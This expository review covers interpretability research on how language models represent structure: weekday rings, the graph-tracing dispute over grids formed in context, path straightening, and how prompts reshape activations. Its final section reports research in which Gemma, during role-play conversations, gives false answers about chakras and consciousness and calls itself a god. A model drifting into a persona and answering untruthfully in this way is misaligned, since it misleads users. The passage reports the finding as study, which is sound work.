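The effect of steering also depends on which ring researchers steer. Gupta and colleagues repeated the arithmetic questions and found that steering the weekday named in the question changed the answer as intended about 70 percent of the time through layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering at the last token never worked before layer 18, but worked 83 percent of the time by layer 31. So at layer 28, Wurgaft and colleagues were mostly steering an answer the model had already computed. Their results show that this ring affects which day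 the model outputs, but not that the model adds days by moving around a ring.

The challenge doesn't necessarily apply to means or character counts, whose intermediate values occur in the data. Running the same early-layer test on a continuous concept would show whether steering generally produces steps or does so only for concepts with a few separate values.

### When an intervention misleads the experimenter

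An activation far from natural ones can change a model's behavior through a mechanism that ordinary text never triggers. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(x − 2), where x is the activation's coordinate along some direction, and its output raises the probability of the word "no". On ordinary text x stays between −1 and 1, so the unit is always off. If a researcher adds 3 to an activation with x = 1, the unit outputs 2 and the model becomes more likely to answer "no". The researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction controls refusal on ordinary text.

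A small displacement can mislead in the opposite way, by having no effect even though the direction matters over larger distances. This may happen when an activation lies where the model is insensitive to small changes. Increasing the strength until the output changes may then push the activation into a region where the output breaks down. Sarfati and colleagues mention both problems, which make the effect of a steering vector at a single strength hard to interpret.

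Activations can be abnormal even when the outputs look normal. For example, the optimizer needed a penalty to avoid a "high-norm shortcut", because a search that rewards only the right output can settle on activations that text never produces. Steering along a fitted curve also carries this risk, because the spline between two weekdays crosses a region that ordinary text rarely reaches. Manifold steering can therefore push activations off the manifold too.

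Wurgaft and colleagues nevertheless suggest that fitting curves to natural activations could make causal explanations more reliable. Some methods explain a network by matching its parts to the steps of a simpler algorithm. Wurgaft and colleagues cite an objection by Sutter and colleagues that these methods allow degenerate solutions if the matching can be arbitrarily complex. Limiting the match to coordinates on a fitted manifold would rule out some of these solutions. But this depends on how accurate the fit is, and many different curves can fit seven points.

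To test whether the weekday ring encodes time of day, Gupta and colleagues gave Llama unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the hour it predicted. Moving the weekday's activation along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day, changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between prompts about late and early times, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. Moving it equally far in a random direction outside the ring changed the prediction by less than 0.03 hours, so the size of the displacement can't explain the larger shifts.

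## Whether a prompt can reorganize representations: the graph-tracing dispute

A language model can arrange its representations of unrelated words into a grid after reading only a long list of those words. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) found this in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that models can reorganize their representations to fit meanings that a prompt defines. Several groups have since reproduced the grid, but they disagree about what it does.

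A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only change which of the reachable activations the model produces. The dispute involves three claims. The weakest is that the geometry appears, meaning that neighbors on a hidden grid get similar activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses the geometry to predict the next word or answer questions. The strongest is that the model builds the geometry in order to use it. A weaker claim can be true without the stronger ones, because a grid could appear without affecting the output, and a model could use a grid that arose as a side effect of something else.

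### Sixteen words on a hidden grid

Park and colleagues assigned 16 common words to random places on a 4-by-4 grid. A random walk starts at one word and keeps moving to a random horizontal or vertical neighbor. The prompt lists the words along the way, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", for up to 1,400 tokens, and never mentions a grid. The model has to predict the next word, and any neighbor of the last word is correct.

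The accuracy score is the total probability the model gives to correct answers. Suppose the last word is "car" and its neighbors are "apple" and "bird". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.8. Words on the grid have three neighbors on average, so guessing at random among the 16 words scores about 0.19. Llama reaches about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

To look for the grid, Park and colleagues took the last 50 tokens of the prompt and averaged one layer's activations over all occurrences of each word. Fifty tokens may not include every word, so they pooled prompts, one starting from each word. They ran PCA on the 16 averages. At layer 26 of 32, the plot had no clear structure for short prompts but resembled the grid for long ones.

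The results were similar for a hexagonal lattice and for a ring, where the prompt lists random pairs of neighbors. One ring placed "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. Their representations were still close together at layer 6 but nearly opposite each other by layer 26. The geometry also appeared in a smaller Llama model and two Gemma models. Other researchers have used the task for different purposes. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how straight the path of activations is.

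### Measuring the fit with Dirichlet energy

A plot can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured how close together neighbors are. The Dirichlet energy is

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each pair of neighbors twice, once in each order.

For example, the three words in the chain apple–car–bird might have activations on a line, with "apple" at 0, "bird" at 1 and "car" at 2. The distance is 2 between "apple" and "car" and 1 between "car" and "bird", so the energy is 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. If "bird" and "car" swap positions on the line, both distances are 1 and the energy falls to 2 × (1 + 1) = 4.

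Energy also falls if all the points move closer together, and it reaches zero if they coincide. Dividing the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, which is 12 in both arrangements, corrects for this. The normalized energy falls from 0.83 to 0.33. Park and colleagues standardized the activations instead and got similar but noisier results.

As the prompt grew longer, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions. The timing fits this inference, but it would also fit a common cause that affects the geometry before it affects the predictions.

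They also considered whether the model merely copies from the prompt. A simple copying rule would succeed whenever the current word has appeared before. If words are drawn at random from a set of 50, the probability that a given word has appeared after 50 draws is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. Llama's accuracy didn't follow the curve this rule would produce, or the similar curve for a rule that requires two appearances. It rose slowly at first and then faster, and the faster rise began only after more context when the grid was larger.

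This rules out perfect copying after one or two appearances, but not copying that becomes more reliable with repetition. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) treats such curves more cautiously, as markers of when copying becomes possible rather than upper bounds on what a model can learn about the graph.

### The days of the week in a new order

The words on the grid had no obvious relation to each other. Park and colleagues also tried the seven days of the week, which already form a circle in calendar order. They put the days on a ring in a shuffled order and listed random pairs of neighbors on that ring.

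At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar ring. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, and the energy fell only in those components as the prompt grew. The prompt therefore added a second arrangement without removing the first, which makes "reorganize" too strong a word for this case.

Nevertheless, the model's predictions followed the calendar only at first. This tendency soon weakened, and with enough examples the model mostly predicted neighbors from the new ring, even though the calendar ring still accounted for more of the variance.

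### Moving a word across the grid

To test whether the geometry affects predictions, Park and colleagues changed the activation at the last word of the prompt. They replaced only its first two principal components with those of another word's average activation. In the grid task, the model's top prediction was then a neighbor of the other word 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent with no intervention and 16 percent with a random one. Replacing three components raised it to 68 percent. In the ring task, the figures were 61 percent with two components and 77 percent with three.

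Later layers evidently respond to these directions, although Park and colleagues describe the causal link as incomplete. But the layers may not treat values along the directions as positions on a grid. Each word has its own pair of coordinates, so replacing the coordinates of "apple" with those of "sand" could make the later layers treat the last word as "sand". They could then look up which words had followed "sand" in the prompt, without using the grid's layout.

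### Copying what came next

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) gives a simpler explanation based on that kind of lookup. Every word that has followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbor of "apple", so a model can predict a valid next word by repeating one of them, without needing a map.

The induction circuit he proposes as the mechanism comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). It combines two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about the preceding token into the current position, so in the sequence "apple bird", the activation at "bird" also contains the information that "apple" came before it. When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to the position right after the earlier "apple" and raises the probability of the token there, "bird". If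 "house" has also followed "apple", the circuit can divide the probability between "bird" and "house".

To find these heads in Llama 3.1 8B, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens, then the same 32 again. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time. He ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each pattern, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero during the grid task.

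Removing the top 4 induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to about 0.60, and removing the top 32 lowered it to about 0.40, but the grid was still visible in the PCA plot. Removing the top 2 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to below 0.60, and removing the top 32 lowered it to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid. Removing 32 random heads from outside both groups left accuracy at about 0.85.

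Removing induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, but the grid remained, so the grid alone can't produce good predictions. This result is more informative than the one for previous-token heads, because removing those damages both the grid and the copying circuit, and the loss of accuracy could come from either.

The ablations don't establish Arditi's claim in the conference abstract that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance. With the top 32 induction heads ablated, the model's accuracy of 0.40 was about twice chance, and accuracy still rose as the prompt grew. Weaker induction heads might explain this, but so might another mechanism.

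### A grid from neighbor mixing

Previous-token heads could also explain the geometry. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbor of the current one, so these heads add information about a neighbor to every activation. Averaging over many occurrences of "apple" then gives a vector for "apple" plus roughly the average of the vectors for its neighbors.

Arditi tested this idea, which he calls neighbor mixing, without a language model. He gave each of the 16 words a random vector eᵢ of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbors' vectors:

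ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/nᵢ) Σ eⱼ,

where the sum runs over the nᵢ neighbors of word i. PCA showed no structure in the original vectors but a clear grid in the mixed ones.

The effect is easy to calculate if the original vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random directions in so many dimensions. A corner word c has two neighbors, a and b, so its mixed vector is

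c + ½a + ½b,

with squared length 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 3/2. The word a, on the edge of the grid, has three neighbors: the corner c and two others, d and f. Its mixed vector is

a + ⅓c + ⅓d + ⅓f,

with squared length 4/3. The two vectors share a and c, so their dot product is ½ + ⅓ = 5/6. Dividing by the lengths gives a cosine of (5/6)/√2, or 0.59, where it was 0 before mixing.

The cosine between the corner word and a word two steps away is 0.12 along the edge and 0.18 diagonally. It is 0 for words three or more steps away, including the opposite corner. One round of mixing therefore makes only nearby words similar, yet PCA recovers the whole grid.

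A ring of ten words shows how this is possible. As with the weekdays, the arrangement breaks down into waves, here with zero to five cycles. Mixing multiplies a wave with k cycles by 1 + cos(36k°), which is 1.81 for one cycle and 1.31 for two. For five cycles it is 0, because neighbors have opposite values and cancel out. Before mixing, the variance is the same in all nine directions that remain after centering, so any two components hold 22 percent of the variance. Afterward, the two waves with one cycle hold 60 percent, and plotting them shows the ten words in order around a circle.

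Individual activations also fit this account. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

Arditi acknowledges that the calculation simplifies what the heads do. A real previous-token head multiplies the earlier activation by a matrix that keeps only a small part of it, so it can't add an exact copy. Many heads and feed-forward blocks in later layers then transform the result again. His experiments cover only the 4-by-4 grid, where copying is enough to solve the task.

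He also doesn't know why the grid appears so late. Previous-token heads work from the start of a prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Averaging over more occurrences can't fully explain the delay, because Park and colleagues used 50-token windows for both short and long prompts.

### Smoothing over context and layers

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a theory that may explain the delay. The theory assumes that attention consists of a few fixed patterns, in which a word attends to its own earlier occurrences, to occurrences of its neighbors, to all words, or to the first token of the prompt. In real models, these patterns accounted for more than 70 percent of the attention connections.

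Under this assumption, the vectors for successive occurrences of a word approach a limit that depends only on the word. The distance between the vector at position k of the prompt and that limit is at most a constant divided by √k. The bound at position 1,600 is a quarter of the bound at position 100, so the geometry would be clearer later in the prompt.

Each layer then smooths the limiting vectors over the graph. Suppose that, on the ring of ten words, a layer replaces each word's vector with an equal mix of itself and the average of its neighbors. A wave that completes one cycle around the ring keeps 90 percent of its size per layer, and a wave that completes two keeps 65 percent. After five layers, they retain 61 and 12 percent. Patterns that vary slowly across the graph come to dominate, and they make a grid or ring visible in a PCA plot.

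This also bears on Park and colleagues' hypothesis that the model runs an internal process that searches for an arrangement with low Dirichlet energy. They prove that, among arrangements that don't collapse to a point, the one with the lowest energy has the slowest-varying patterns as its main components. Those patterns had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 with the model's actual components for the grid and the ring, and about 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

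Yang and colleagues reply that smoothing produces the same patterns without any search. Smoothing lowers the total energy by shrinking fast-varying patterns, but the energy doesn't reach zero because slow-varying patterns remain. After correcting for the overall size of the activations, they found that energy in the slowest patterns even increased from layer to layer.

The theory takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain how training produces them. It also doesn't quite describe Arditi's mechanism, because it requires attention to spread over all of a word's neighbors in proportion to their frequency, whereas a previous-token head attends to one neighbor at a time. Real models can also be far from the theory's limit. With the days of the week, the calendar ring varies quickly along the shuffled order, so enough smoothing should remove it, but it was still the largest pattern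 at layer 21.

Yang and colleagues tested a prediction of the theory by replacing 1 percent of the steps in the walk with jumps to random words. Once the prompt was long enough, the model's predictions contained almost no invalid steps. But copying could produce the same result, since a circuit that favors frequent successors would also rarely predict the random jumps.

### Removing the grid's directions

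Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested more directly whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the grid by removing the grid and leaving the heads in place. He repeated the experiment ten times with the same words in the same places, found three directions that captured most of the grid's position in activation space, and removed them. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent. Removing three random directions left it at 89.7 percent.

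So the grid's directions matter for predicting the next word. But random directions are a weak control, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain little information of any kind, whereas the ones Ransome removed are those that best distinguish the 16 words. Removing them may have made it harder for the model to recognize the current word. A better control would remove three directions that distinguish the words equally well but are unrelated to the grid.

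Removing 32 "copy heads", which appear to be previous-token heads, left accuracy at 28 percent, and removing the grid's directions as well reduced it to 20 percent, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads contribute to the prediction. He also found that when the same words were moved to new places in the grid, the grid's directions were almost unrelated to the original ones. Neighbor mixing would produce this result, because the vector it adds to each word depends on that word's neighbors.

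### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model infers which graph produced the text or only copies transitions. They mixed walks on a 16-word grid with walks on a 16-word ring, in segments of 100 tokens. In one version, both graphs used the same words but with different neighbors.

When half of the segments came from each graph, a PCA plot showed the grid in one pair of components and the ring in another. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying transitions would have produced a single blend of the two. But principal components are always at right angles to each other, and a blend might produce much the same plot. If the two graphs arrange the words independently, a pattern that varies slowly on one looks like noise on the other. Neighbor mixing on both graphs would therefore tend to put their slowly varying patterns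 into different components.

Their normalized energy also rose, from 0.785 for short prompts to 0.828 for long ones, whereas a better match to the graph should lower it. However, the increase is within the reported margin of 0.076.

They found that the model needed more context to adopt the grid than the ring, and they attribute this to a preference for simpler structures. Listing the grid's 24 links takes 96 bits, compared with 64 bits for the ring's 16. But copying could also be slower on the grid, because it has 48 possible transitions to the ring's 32, so each one recurs less often in a prompt of the same length.

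The interventions test more directly whether the model uses this information. Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts, one from each graph, with both prompts in a pair ending in the same word. They copied the activation at the last word from the run on one graph into the run on the other, and measured how far the model's preference shifted toward the first graph's neighbors. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch), the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

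To test whether this went beyond copying, they looked at neighbors that had never appeared next to the last word in the receiving prompt. Inserting the activation at layers 26 and 30 also favored these neighbors. But the activation came from a run on 1,400 tokens of the other graph, where the same transitions could have appeared many times. A late activation may already contain the answer that the induction heads found in that run, so this result doesn't distinguish inference from copying.

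Steering gives better evidence of a general signal for the current graph because it applies one vector to many prompts. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the activations for 1,000 grid prompts and for 1,000 ring prompts, then subtracted the ring average from the grid average. They added five times the difference to the last activation in new ring prompts, which moved the preference 45 percent of the way toward the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 2 percent, and a vector from prompts with shuffled labels had almost no effect.

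The steering vector had much less effect on transitions that weren't in the prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore propose that induction circuits and a representation of the graph's overall structure both contribute to the prediction. The steering result is evidence that the model has a signal for which graph is current. The model could use this signal to favor one set of remembered transitions over another, without using a word's position on the grid.

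### Tasks that copying can't solve

Predicting the next word of a walk is a poor test for a map, because a model can do well by copying. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks where copying doesn't work as well. They studied three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, using grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. As the prompts grew longer, the activations generally came to match the graphs, which Park and colleagues had also found.

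Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In the prefilled condition, the walk was the start of the model's own reply, which the model continued. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, so several formatting tokens came between its last word and the reply. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, even with longer prompts. The geometry was about as good in the instruction condition, or slightly better.

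Induction circuits would explain the gap. An induction head attends to what followed the current token earlier in the text. In the instruction condition, the current token is a formatting token with no successor in the walk, so the model would first have to retrieve the walk's last word.

In their second experiment, adaptive world modeling, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of a rule such as "two steps down", which pairs each word with the word two places below it on the grid. The model then had to give the partner of a new word. Words that far apart never follow each other in the walk, so the model can't get the answer by copying the new word's successor.

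All four models did poorly. Their best scores, about 40 percent, were on the 4-by-4 grid. For one-step rules, a model could score 33 percent on that grid and 53 percent on a line of 16 words by naming a random neighbor, so even moderate scores on those rules are weak evidence that it had found the rule.

Lepori and colleagues ran a control to check whether the models had failed to understand the examples. They gave the models an explicit map that listed each word with its coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 percent on the 4-by-4 grid, so most of the difficulty came from having to work out the map from the walk.

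They also found that the geometry of the words matched the grid less well inside the examples than in the walk. Neighbor mixing would predict this for two-step rules, since the word before an answer is no longer its neighbor. This finding also complicates the conclusion that the models had a map of the grid but didn't use it, because the map had partly disappeared in the examples, where the task required it.

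Lepori and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on walks of 1,500 tokens. The models were two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, all from 2025. They did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given an explicit map, the Gemini models solved tasks with the same rules almost perfectly. When asked what structure had produced a walk, they usually mentioned the right grid. Hints about the grid's size improved the reasoning models' results but did not make them perfect.

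Limiting the written reasoning usually hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, but turning it off sometimes helped Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably. Lepori and colleagues couldn't inspect these models' activations, so the results measure whether the models can use a map from the prompt, regardless of how they represent it.

They conclude that representations learned from a prompt are largely inert, meaning that they can be decoded but the model hardly uses them. This holds for the new tasks they tried. It doesn't contradict Ransome's evidence that the same kind of geometry contributes to predicting the next word, because a model can use a representation for one task but not another.

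### Showing the model other grids first

The representations may also become active when the prompt shows how to use them. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, its own examples of the rule "two steps right", and an answer. The words were in different places each time, so the models couldn't copy an earlier answer.

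Demonstrations improved accuracy in all three Qwen3 models on five kinds of grid, though the gains leveled off as the number of demonstrations grew. They helped even when their graphs had a different shape from the one in the question. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used only three tasks, all with the same words in the same places.

Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that projects each word's activation onto a few coordinates and predicts whether two words are neighbors from the distance between them. The probe worked about equally well with and without demonstrations, and the normalized energy hardly changed either, so the improvement didn't come from a better representation of the grid. However, a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, because the information about the grid lay in largely different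 directions.

Matsutani and colleagues then tested whether the models used the map. They removed the probe's directions from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this up to 20 times to catch further copies of the map. The resulting drop in accuracy, relative to removing random directions, was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations than when it didn't. The demonstrations therefore seem to have made the models rely more on the map. They note that the random control doesn't rule out a similar effect from removing other task-relevant information.

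### Whether the model builds the grid in order to use it

Even if a model uses the geometry, the geometry may not have formed for that purpose. Arditi used random tokens unrelated to grids to identify the previous-token heads. These heads help copy repeated sequences in any text, which is probably why training produced them. The grid could still be a side effect of running them on a random walk.

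Two results suggest that the grid forms whether or not the model goes on to use it. Lepori and colleagues found that the grid's geometry was just as good in the instruction condition, where predictions often failed, as in the prefilled condition, where they succeeded. Matsutani and colleagues found that the geometry was no better with 32 demonstrations than with none, although accuracy rose. If the model built the geometry for a task, we would expect it to be better when the task needs it.

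The move to new directions is the best evidence on the other side, since demonstrations might lead the model to put the map where later layers can read it. But adding text to a prompt shifts activations for many reasons. One could compare demonstrations of the rule with walks of the same length that don't demonstrate it, and check whether the map moves to the same directions in both cases. If it does, the longer prompt probably caused the move.

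## How conversation, role and task change the geometry

People usually ask a language model questions, give it instructions or talk to it for an hour, rather than give it a random walk of a thousand words. These uses don't change the weights, so any effect on the geometry comes from the context. This matters in practice because a shape or direction found with one prompt may not have the same meaning with another.

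### How straight the path is

As a model reads a text, its activations at one layer form a path with one point per token. Curvature measures how sharply this path turns. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activations at three successive tokens, the steps between them are v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₂. The curvature at x₂ is the angle between the steps:

c = arccos(v₁ · v₂ / (‖v₁‖‖v₂‖)).

The steps between the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1) are (2, 0) and (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between these steps is 0.71, so the angle is 45 degrees. On a straight path, every angle is 0. Straightening is the average angle at the first layer minus the average angle at a later layer, so a fall from 110 to 95 degrees is a straightening of 15 degrees.

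When successive activations are unrelated, the angle between one step and the next is 120 degrees rather than 90. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the first step (x₂ − x₁) moves toward x₂ and the second (x₃ − x₂) moves away from it, so the cosine of the angle between them is −½. A path can therefore straighten considerably and still be far from a line.

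In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues measured straightening in Gemma 2 27B. On 600 narrative passages, straightening grew through the early layers, peaked in layers 15 to 25 of 46 and declined toward the output. Shuffling the tokens within each passage reduced it, so straightening depends on token order as well as architecture. The measure is based on the hypothesis that a straighter path makes the next token easier to predict, because the model can extend the last step.

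They also used the graph-tracing task, with 36 words on a 6-by-6 grid. They inserted new five-word walks near the start or near the end of a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. In the middle layers, the path through these words was 0.75 standard deviations straighter when the walk came near the end. Across five context lengths, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the model's scores for valid neighbors, and at 0.87 with the gap between those scores and the scores for other words.

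A correlation of 0.99 between five averages is weak evidence of a link, because both quantities rise with context. Even the numbers 1 to 5 and their squares have a correlation of 0.98. Straightening could also be a side effect of the grid appearing in the activations. Away from the edges of a flat grid, a random walk is equally likely to go straight on, turn left, turn right or double back. These turns are 0, 90, 90 and 180 degrees, so they average 90. If the words had unrelated vectors, the first three moves would each give a turn of 120 degrees and doubling back would still give 180, for an average of 135. Forming the grid would therefore reduce the average turn by 45 degrees, whether or not the model used the grid to predict anything.

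Hosseini and colleagues argue that the model doesn't rely only on copying, since showing it the test walk once beforehand made almost no difference. But copying requires only the individual links between words, and each link had already occurred about eight times on average. In a harder and more informative version of the task, each position on a hidden grid had four related words, and the walk showed one of them at random. The model preferred valid neighbors even when the two words had never appeared together, and the path was again straighter after a long context. Copying exact pairs can't explain this, although copying that treats related words alike might.

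Straightening followed a different pattern when the prompt consisted of separate examples, such as "Q: Latvia" followed by "A: Riga". Adding examples straightened the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not through the answer. With multiple-choice riddles, eight examples straightened the path through the options but made it less straight through the answer.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that in-context learning uses several mechanisms, which they compare to the tools of a Swiss Army knife. They may be right, but their results support a narrower claim, that straightening is not a general sign of learning from context. A single copying mechanism could make a repeated template predictable without affecting the path through a new answer. In the question-and-answer tasks, they analyzed only correctly answered examples, so they couldn't test whether straighter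 paths accompany correct answers. To show that the mechanisms differ, they would need to find components whose removal hurts performance on one task but not another, and they did not run such tests. Other geometric measures do rise with success on structured tasks, as the parallelism score did in Zeng and Wang's guessing game.

### How an instruction moves a set of points

A more direct approach is to compare the same content under different instructions. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) did this for about 1,000 words in 23 models. They recorded each word's activation in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept:", and in five others, such as one about the word's sensory properties. Subtracting a word's neutral activation from its activation in another sentence gives an arrow from the first to the second.

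Words with many close neighbors in meaning moved less, with rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 in the four models reported in detail. The arrows of concrete words deviated less from the average direction than those of abstract words (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, but the pattern of movement carried over between models. For a held-out word, Hu and colleagues found which other words moved similarly in one model, then averaged those words' arrows in a second model. This predicted the held-out word's arrow in the second model better than the same procedure with shuffled weights.

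Hu and colleagues also conclude that no single direction dominates, partly because the first principal component of the arrows explained only 7 to 15 percent of their variance. But standard PCA subtracts the average arrow first, so it can't detect a shift that all words share. Their other measure implies that a typical arrow was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction. Unrelated arrows would be almost 90 degrees apart, so the words shared a substantial part of their movement.

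Activations can undergo a large shared shift and also change shape. Suppose four stories have activations at (±2, ±1) when the prompt asks about their topic, where the first coordinate encodes topic and the second encodes emotion. When the prompt asks about emotion instead, they move to (10 ± 1, ±2), keeping their signs. The average squared movement is 102, and shifting every point by (10, 0) accounts for 100 of it, or 98 percent. But the shift alone leaves all distances unchanged, so stories that differ only in topic would stay 4 apart instead of ending up 2 apart, and stories that differ only in emotion would stay 2 apart instead of ending up 4 apart. Rotating the points or enlarging them all equally wouldn't produce the new distances either. That requires halving the first coordinate and doubling the second.

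In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied three language models and three models that also process images. They fitted increasingly flexible maps from the activations under one prompt to those under another, and tested each map on new stories or images. Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling explained much of the change between prompts. An affine map, which can also stretch and mix coordinates, was the first to nearly reproduce the arrangement of activations under the new prompt. Inserting the mapped activations into a run with the old prompt also brought the outputs closer to those for the new prompt.

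The affine map also works on new stories, which suggests that information about emotion was already available in a linear form when the prompt asked about topic. If so, the new instruction mainly makes that information more prominent. The model doesn't literally apply the map, however, because it computes the activations afresh from each prompt.

### A circle for one question, clusters for another

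Stretching can turn one shape into another. To test for particular shapes, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from the distances that a hypothesis predicts. For dates on a circle, with δ the difference between two dates as a fraction of a year, the predicted distance is

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)).

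This gives 2 for dates half a year apart, 1.41 for a quarter of a year and 0.02 for December 31 and January 1. On a straight line, the last pair would be the farthest apart. The method finds the linear projection W whose distances between projected activations best match d. It then measures the mismatch on held-out activations, which is called the stress:

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ².

Repeating this for a line, a circle, clusters and other shapes shows which shape fits best. The method compares only the shapes the researcher proposes, and their scores are often close.

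Tiblias and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B sentences about three people and the dates on which they did something. At the last token of the prompt, the dates formed a circle when the model had to name the person who came first, and clusters when it had to name the person born in a particular season. The researchers describe this as the model reshaping the manifold for the task. But the question comes after the dates, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the dates are identical in both cases. The model arranges the information differently only at a later token.

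Adding noise along the projected directions at the date tokens lowered accuracy, while equal noise in small random subspaces had no detectable effect. This shows that the model uses information about the date, but not that the information has to be arranged in a circle.

Conflicting results about the weekdays may also come from taking measurements at different tokens. When Park and colleagues put the days in a shuffled order by listing neighbors, the calendar ring remained the largest pattern. In *Context Is King* (2026), David and Fomin instead stated the new order as a rule and recorded the last activation before the answer. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distances between the days' activations had a correlation of 0.87 with distances in the new order and −0.03 with distances in the calendar. A rule that placed the same days in a family tree produced the layers of a tree instead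 of a ring.

The calendar order was still present at the token for the day, however, and the new order took over only toward the end of the sentence. Some smaller models kept the calendar ring even there. David and Fomin also found the new order with prompts that only mentioned a day, so the new order didn't just reflect the answer to a question about the next day. When they replaced one day's activation with another's, the model named the day that followed the substituted day in the new order. As in the grid task, the model could have looked up the answer, here in the stated list, without using the new ring.

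Position also mattered in the graph-tracing task. Demonstrations hardly changed the geometry of the walk, but Matsutani and colleagues found that the representations of the words in the examples of the rule matched the grid better as the number of demonstrations grew. Demonstrations can therefore improve the geometry at the tokens where the model has to use it.

### When false answers look factual

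A conversation can reverse the apparent meaning of a direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They added each answer in turn and recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from false ones.

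For each question, the margin is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one. If the scores are 2 and −1, the margin is 3. If they become −1 and 1, the margin is −2, and the probe ranks the false answer as more factual.

The first test was a short exchange that declared "opposite day" and included two deliberately wrong answers. The factuality probe's margin became negative, as did the margin of a similar probe for ethical answers. The factuality probe might have learned which answer the model is expected to give rather than which one is factual, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, where the expected answer was no longer always the factual one.

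They then tested the new probe in two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as the table shows.

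| Accuracy of the model's answers (%) | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

What counts as the factual answer about a model's consciousness is open to dispute, so the chakra results are easier to interpret.

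Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations, which other models had written, as if Gemma had produced its side. Holding the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a conscious model named Gemma. The reversal appeared in all layers where the probe worked reliably. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

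Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing, and its underlying knowledge hasn't changed. When the model criticized its earlier answers in one further exchange, the chakra margin moved much of the way back, which supports this interpretation.

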